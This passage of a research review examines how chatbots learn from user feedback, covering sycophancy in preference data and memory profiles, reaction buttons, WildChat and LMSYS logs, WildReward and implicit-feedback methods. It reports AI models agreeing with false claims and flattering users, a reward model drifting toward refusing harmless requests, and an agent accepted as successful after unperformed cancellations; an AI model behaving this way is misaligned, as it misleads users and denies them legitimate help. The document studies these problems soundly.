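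The researchers call this preference weak and note that it is often strongest where agreement is deserved. When a factual claim was valid, the preferred answer agreed with it more often than the other answer did, by about 14 points in both Helpful and Harmless and Chatbot Arena. The preferred answer agreed inappropriately only slightly more often than the other, by 2.3 points in Helpful and Harmless, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The researchers conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

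Those differences are small partly because many pairs tied, and a reward model learns little about agreement from two equally agreeable answers. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both Helpful and Harmless and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. When exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, that answer won 58% of the time in Helpful and Harmless, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A reward model that turned a 59% win rate into a fixed bonus for agreeing would add 0.36 points, and RLHF with β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35.

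Whether that would happen depends on the reward model's ability to recognise false claims. A model without this ability would learn to reward agreement in general, even from mostly sound labels, while one that had it might learn to reward agreement mainly where it was deserved. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the labels to test it.

Chatbot Arena looks the most worrying of the three. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or other people, agreeable answers had an advantage of 23.4 points there, compared with 3.4 in Helpful and Harmless and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's advantage for agreeable answers was also larger on high-stakes subjects (16.3 points) than on low-stakes ones (7.8), while Helpful and Harmless showed the opposite pattern. When only one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, Arena's voters preferred the other 74% of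 the time. That preference is sensible, but a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn from it to penalise all corrections.

Community Alignment's near-zero result could reflect its more varied annotators and its focus on values, as the researchers suggest, or the large share of pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable. Three graders agreed only modestly on which answer in a pair was more validating (a kappa of 0.29 to 0.41), though all three found a positive difference in every dataset. Random grading errors would tend to make a preference for agreement look smaller, so the true differences may be somewhat larger than the published ones. Training on PRISM's ratings also made a model slightly more sycophantic, so ratings can have the same effect as choices.

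Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the pressure to agree either. The same researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using scores from a language model that followed written criteria. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote one set of criteria emphasising each value and another favouring its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first kind agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second kind. For 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions. Badly worded criteria can therefore teach a model to agree too much, although the effect was only 3 percentage points even with values chosen to produce it.

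### Profiles can make a finished model more agreeable

OpenAI's update also involved memory, which the company said had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports a controlled test of memory's effect on sycophancy in 14 models. A language model wrote each of the 3,298 test messages while imitating one of 953 invented users, and each message contained a false, disputed or unverifiable claim.

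Adding a one-paragraph description of the matching user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. All 14 models became worse, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o went from about 28% to 46%. A description of a different user made little difference, so the increase depended on the match between the user and the message.

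The description had less effect when it was further from the message, adding only 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of questions and answers about science, mathematics and coding separated the two. Past conversations also raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even if they came from a different user.

These figures probably overstate what happens in products. The language model wrote each message around a particular user's traits to make disagreement awkward, and real chatbot memories are less complete and orderly than the paragraph used in the test. The test also contained no valid claims, so it can't show whether profiles make models more willing to agree with people who are right. But the effect appears without further training, and a developer who tests a chatbot without its memory could miss it, however good the reward model is.

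### What hearts and thumbs leave out

A heart in Meta AI expresses warmth or gratitude, often for a whole conversation, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT is closer to a judgment of an answer. Meta's heart reward also had no negative reaction to learn from, only the absence of a heart, which is ambiguous. Developers can at least use the thumbs-down to find failures that people notice. They can't use either company's buttons to find failures that people miss, because someone who is pleased with a false answer will press the same button as someone who is pleased with a true one.

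A second Meta team found further problems while building AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, were openly trying to increase engagement, so they had no objection in principle to rewarding what people like. They tried hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user replied within ten minutes. In a small study, predicted thumbs-ups and replies rose and fell with the scores of their main reward model, which learned from trained annotators. They still decided against using such predictions directly as a reward, for four reasons:

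- Users tend to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore favours a long answer over a useful question.
- Thumbs-ups often come at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the activity, for instance between romantic role-play and requests for images. A model can predict reactions by recognising the activity.
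- Predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, but the second closely matches the goodbyes in Meta AI, and the third is the weakness that Han and colleagues' test on Anthropic's pairs could not detect. The team kept annotators' preferences as the main reward and used predicted thumbs-ups and replies only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers for the training data, which limits how far a model can exploit them. One of the team's releases had shown the danger of optimizing too far against any learned reward. On prompts from users, a reward model scored that version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet engagement among its users fell by 2.9%.

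After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Tracking return visits, the obvious measure, might not have prevented the April update, since people came back to it more often in the A/B test. Meta had chosen the heart partly because it correlated with return visits. People might have tired of the flattery after a few months, but a short test can't show that. More directly, OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a launch over testers' concerns even when the A/B results were good.

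Buttons still provide information that annotators can't, such as which of two accurate and safe answers people enjoy more. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot learned from the heart reward on a separate set of prompts, so a charming answer could earn a high reward there whether or not it helped. For future work, they propose using hearts mainly to measure enjoyment, by giving the heart reward only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

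## WildChat and LMSYS: reading feedback from conversation logs

Few chatbot users press a reaction button, but many write another message, which may show what they thought of the last answer. Two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, let researchers outside the big AI companies study these messages.

### Who is in the logs

Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected the conversations in *WildChat* (2024) by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and neither required an account. Users had to accept an agreement on data collection and then confirm in a second window that their data might be published. Between April 2023 and May 2024, users at 204,736 internet addresses had about 1.04 million conversations with the chatbots. The most common locations were the United States (22%),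 Russia (16%) and China (10%).

Zhao and colleagues expect that many users worked in IT, given the host website, and that others came from Reddit forums where people had shared the link. They warn that these users may have asked a lot of coding questions, but in their own sample of English conversations, only 7% were about code, while 62% asked for help with writing. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, shows a distinct cluster of people who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Anonymity may have attracted requests that people would not make from a registered account. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of users' messages in WildChat, compared with 3% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

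LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the conversations come from a demonstration page for the chatbot Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena. Prompts average 70 tokens, compared with 296 in WildChat, and 78% of messages are in English, compared with 53% in WildChat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes LMSYS users as people testing chatbots and WildChat users as people trying to complete tasks. The description of LMSYS users fits visitors to Arena better than visitors to the Vicuna page.

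Neither log is much use for studying individuals, because an address may not correspond to one person and most addresses appear only briefly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a larger WildChat release that runs to July 2025 and, after some cleaning, has 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. The paper treats its results about users with caution. It also drops all data from September 2024 onwards, because huge spikes in traffic suggest that much of the later activity was not ordinary conversation.

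Anyone who did not want their conversations published is missing from WildChat. A company's private logs have a similar gap if users can opt out of having their chats used for training. People who opt out may well have different questions and tastes from those who don't, and nobody can check this from the log.

### Turning "no, shorter" into a label

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, reads the answer and writes "no, shorter". The label belongs to the answer that came before this message, and developers usually produce it in three steps:

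1. A language model reads the conversation and decides whether the new message comments on the previous answer.
2. If it does, the model assigns a category. Liu and colleagues use one category for praise and four for complaints: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault, pointing out a fault and how to correct it, and asking for missing information. "No, shorter" belongs to the third kind of complaint.
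3. The developer turns the category into a training signal. The old answer can receive a low score, or a model can write an improved answer, which then counts as preferred to the old one.

The second step depends heavily on definitions. If someone gets a recipe and then asks how long the dish will keep, Liu and colleagues' scheme could treat the question as a complaint about missing information. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and therefore as mildly positive, so the same message could lower the reward under one scheme and raise it under the other.

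Estimates of how common feedback is also differ widely. Liu and colleagues read every user message in 109 conversations. The second user message contained feedback in 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of the 74 usable LMSYS ones, and from the fifth on, almost every message contained it. Peng and colleagues had a language model classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, and it labeled 17% as complaints, 1% as praise and 82% as neither.

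Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. The WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues read had about six user messages each, while 59% of all WildChat conversations end after one exchange. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which other researchers had already found feedback. The lower estimate is probably more accurate for WildChat as a whole.

Finding the feedback automatically is also hard. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples in its prompt, to detect feedback in the 109 conversations. It found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and it was right about 61% of the messages it flagged.

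Refusals were not a major cause of complaints. They made up less than 3% of answers in both logs, and the share was about the same before complaints, before praise and in random samples. Praise was more troubling, because the messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts to get round a model's safety training, so a developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward those too.

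### Complaints as training data

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model improve. From each log they took 20,000 conversations in which the detector had found a complaint. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each original message, either from scratch or after seeing the old answer and the complaint. As a control, it also answered 20,000 messages chosen at random. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers.

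GPT-4 scored the results on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short ones that people wrote for the purpose. WildBench has 1,024 longer and harder ones from users of the WildChat chatbots, of which the team used 500. These are the scores for training on WildChat, where higher is better:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
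| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random messages, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Messages before a complaint, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same messages, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Across both logs, answers that used the user's complaint beat the random control in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench but lost all four on WildBench. Most of Mistral's large improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which it could do just as well with random messages.

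The WildBench losses probably occur because complaints often add a requirement that was not in the original request. After "no, shorter", GPT-4o-mini writes a short summary, and the small model learns to give that summary to someone who never mentioned length. Consistent with this explanation, a reward model tested on WildChat preferred the answer that used the complaint to the one written from scratch in 44% of cases when it was given the complaint, but in only 9% when it was given just the original request. WildBench prompts tend to state what the user wants in detail, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated preferences can violate more instructions.

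Using only whether the feedback was positive or negative did not reliably help either. Training Vicuna with KTO to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

### Is the judge at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that AI judges fail to detect this. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions and had another model plant an error in each, using four methods. One method reversed cause and effect. Another left out something essential, such as the condition in a database command that limits which accounts it deletes. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the answers with and without feedback explaining the correction. The researchers repeated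 the test on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

A stronger Gemini model checked whether each revision fixed the fault. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not.

| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
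|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are convincing. Feedback clearly helped, and the judge often missed corrections of errors that a strong model could not find unaided. The judge could also declare a tie, so missing a correction did not always mean choosing the worse answer. Revisions made without feedback more often changed style, which the judge seems to have favored.

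The results for real complaints are harder to interpret. The automatic check for fixes agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The check also used the complaint, while the comparison used only the original request. A revision can resolve the complaint without being a better answer to the request, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable.

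Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question. A language model judged that just 48% of complaints did. The rest depended on the user, such as someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, which may partly explain their poor results. GPT-4 did their scoring, so judge bias may also have contributed. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers and did not train any, so their expectation that the benefit will carry over to training is untested.

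Both studies are consistent with the idea that a complaint is good evidence of how to repair one answer for one person, but weaker evidence of what other people want. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training by splitting each message into parts. A part is a fix if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, and a refinement if it only selects among valid answers. "No, shorter" is a fix if the user had set a word limit and a refinement if not. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, while a second component learns when a refinement applies.

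Another option is to keep refinements with the person who made them. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the changes one user requests over many conversations, so that changes specific to one task tend to cancel out. Its main test of personalisation used 40 simulated users, and PRISM-X showed that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones.

### A reward model built from reactions

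*WildReward* takes a different approach and pools the reactions of many users into a score for any answer. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted WildChat follow-ups into five levels, and Peng and colleagues dropped the neutral ones. That left about 186,000 answers with labels from 1 to 4: rejection, correction, engagement and satisfaction. The reward model predicts the probability that an answer's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these to 1. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is

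1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6

No preference pairs are needed, and scores for different prompts are meant to be comparable.

The version of WildReward built on Qwen3-8B recognised errors well, scoring 69.7% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained the same underlying model on 26 million curated pairs and reached 70.1% on the hard pairs, but it beat WildReward by 7 to 8 points on the normal and easy ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, which would teach a reward model not to favour long answers.

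It was less good at predicting preferences, scoring 62.5% on a benchmark of human choices, in the middle of the range for eight older reward models (59.2% to 64.6%). A log with 17 complaints for every expression of thanks probably contains more information about failures than about which of two good answers people prefer. Explicit praise is so rare that most of the positive labels must come from assuming that a user who asks a relevant follow-up question is satisfied.

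Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, so Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints and correct the labels. It corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The table shows the surprisingly large effect on the smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's safety questions.

| | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 572 corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
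| With them | 90.4% | 72.0% |

The corrections were worthwhile because they raised average accuracy on the two groups from 63% to 81%. But they also made the model favour refusals of harmless requests more often, which suggests that it shifted towards refusals in general as well as becoming better at judging when they are appropriate.

With the same amount of data, reward models did better when trained on the reactions of ten times as many people, which supports using logs rather than a small group of annotators. Training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on fresh answers ranked by WildReward also raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when ArmoRM, the older open reward model, ranked the answers.

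Some of this success may come from gpt-oss-120b's training rather than the users' reactions, since its input included the answers when it classified the reactions. A good control would be to have gpt-oss-120b grade the same answers without the follow-up messages and train a reward model on those grades.

The logs also record reactions to old models. Most WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, and a newer model may no longer make the same mistakes. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* that a model filtering its own training data can't always distinguish noise from feedback that is surprising to the model because it has yet to learn from it.

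### Silence is not dislike

Most users give no feedback on the answers they get, and developers have to decide how to treat those answers. Peng and colleagues leave them out. Meta counted every answer without a heart as a negative. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, identify two problems with learning from signals such as copying or sharing an answer. Satisfied users often do nothing, so the lack of a reaction doesn't show that a user disliked the answer. Satisfied users also react to some kinds of answer far more often than to others.

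Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 warm replies to people who want to talk and 1,000 replies containing code:

| | Warm replies | Code replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 (60%) | 900 (90%) |
| Satisfied users who react | 10% | 2% |
| Reactions in the log | 60 | 18 |
| Silent users | 940 | 982 |
| Silent users who were satisfied | 540 (57%) | 882 (90%) |

The code replies satisfied more people, but the log has more than three times as many reactions to the warm ones. A reward model trained with silence counted as dislike will learn success rates of 6% for the warm replies and 1.8% for the code replies, which ranks them in the wrong order. Leaving out the silent cases doesn't help, because only positive reactions would remain.

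If the developer knows the reaction rates, the correction is simple: 60/0.10 = 600 and 18/0.02 = 900. Usually nobody knows them, so the method of Wang and colleagues, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each answer. One is the probability s that the user was satisfied, and the other is the probability a that a satisfied user would react. A reaction counts as a satisfied user. A silent user counts as partly satisfied, in proportion to

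s(1 − a) / (1 − sa)

For a code reply with s = 0.90 and a = 0.02, this is 0.882/0.982 = 0.898. Counting each of the 18 reactions as 1 and each of the 982 silent users as 0.898 gives 900, the correct total. Training alternates between computing these fractions and using them to improve the estimates of s and a.

Wang and colleagues prove that the corrected training loss is right on average, provided that the fractions are right. This condition is hard to meet because the log shows only how often people react, which is the product of s and a. A reaction rate of 1.8% fits 90% satisfaction with 2% of satisfied users reacting, but it also fits 30% satisfaction with 6% reacting. It even fits 2% satisfaction with 90% reacting, since the formulas treat the two probabilities alike. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the log, such as asking a random sample of users whether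 they were satisfied.

The method also assumes that only satisfied users react, which is false if someone copies a bad answer to complain about it elsewhere. Satisfaction and the tendency to react must also be independent once the prompt and answer are known, which fails if the most satisfied users are also the most inclined to react. Wang and colleagues tested the method on three labelled datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, by hiding most of the labels according to reaction rates they had set. They report that it learned accurate reward models, but these tests don't show that it would recover the right rates from real copying and sharing.

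### Mouse movements and gaze

Using behaviour that every user produces would avoid some of the problems with relying on rare reactions. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), 59 workers on Mechanical Turk asked chatbots 1,336 questions about topics they picked. A website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases, they saw two answers side by side and chose one.

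Reward models that read only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier reached 64% using features such as how long someone spent on each answer and how far down they read. Chang and colleagues selected its 50 features using the full dataset, including the choices they later tested it on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without that selection, it reached 61%, still higher than the reward models.

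The mouse features contributed more than the gaze features. Removing the mouse features lowered accuracy from 64% to 61%, while removing the gaze features lowered it to 63%. The mouse follows the gaze closely in long answers because people have to scroll, but in short answers it may rest anywhere.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. An AI judge's scores, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.35 when the predictions used mouse features and by 0.12 when they came from a text-only reward model. Surprisingly, predictions from mouse and gaze together were more accurate than those from the mouse alone but raised scores by only 0.19. Training on the workers' actual choices raised them least, by 0.11, though the training method was slightly different. Predicting choices more accurately evidently doesn't always improve a chatbot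 more.

This classifier needs a recording of someone reading the answer, so it can label answers people have already seen but cannot replace an ordinary reward model, which must also score new drafts. The workers knew they had to choose between the answers and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so they probably read more attentively than ordinary users. In PRISM-X, the model people wrote to most was a poor predictor of the one they rated highest.

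### When the user cannot see the result

A user's reaction can be clear and sincere but still wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small models that worked on tasks for simulated users by day and were trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased those users. A second model chose those attempts by reading the user's request and reaction, without seeing the result.

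The first version of this second model learned mostly from WildReward's labels. It correctly classified 94% of unseen WildChat reactions as positive or negative, but it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. Its successor, trained on more varied data, made similar mistakes. In a simulated online shop, three of five runs collapsed after the model learned on its first night from polite users who had given up.

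Kongsilp's third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict. In the shop, where users knew whether they had got the right product, four of five runs scored 53–60 out of 100 after two weeks, compared with 63 for training on the true outcomes. These runs fell to 9–22 by day 60, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. The cause is unclear.

Kongsilp then applied the same method to a customer-service test. The customer sees only the conversation, not the database that shows whether the agent changed a booking. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not done so. In these runs, 80% of the conversations that the method accepted as successes were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of the two models fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%,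 so wrong verdicts do not explain the whole decline. There were only three runs of each kind.

Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and combining it with other evidence elsewhere. A developer applying this to chat logs would give more weight to "it still crashes" after a piece of code than to "thanks" after an answer about drug interactions.
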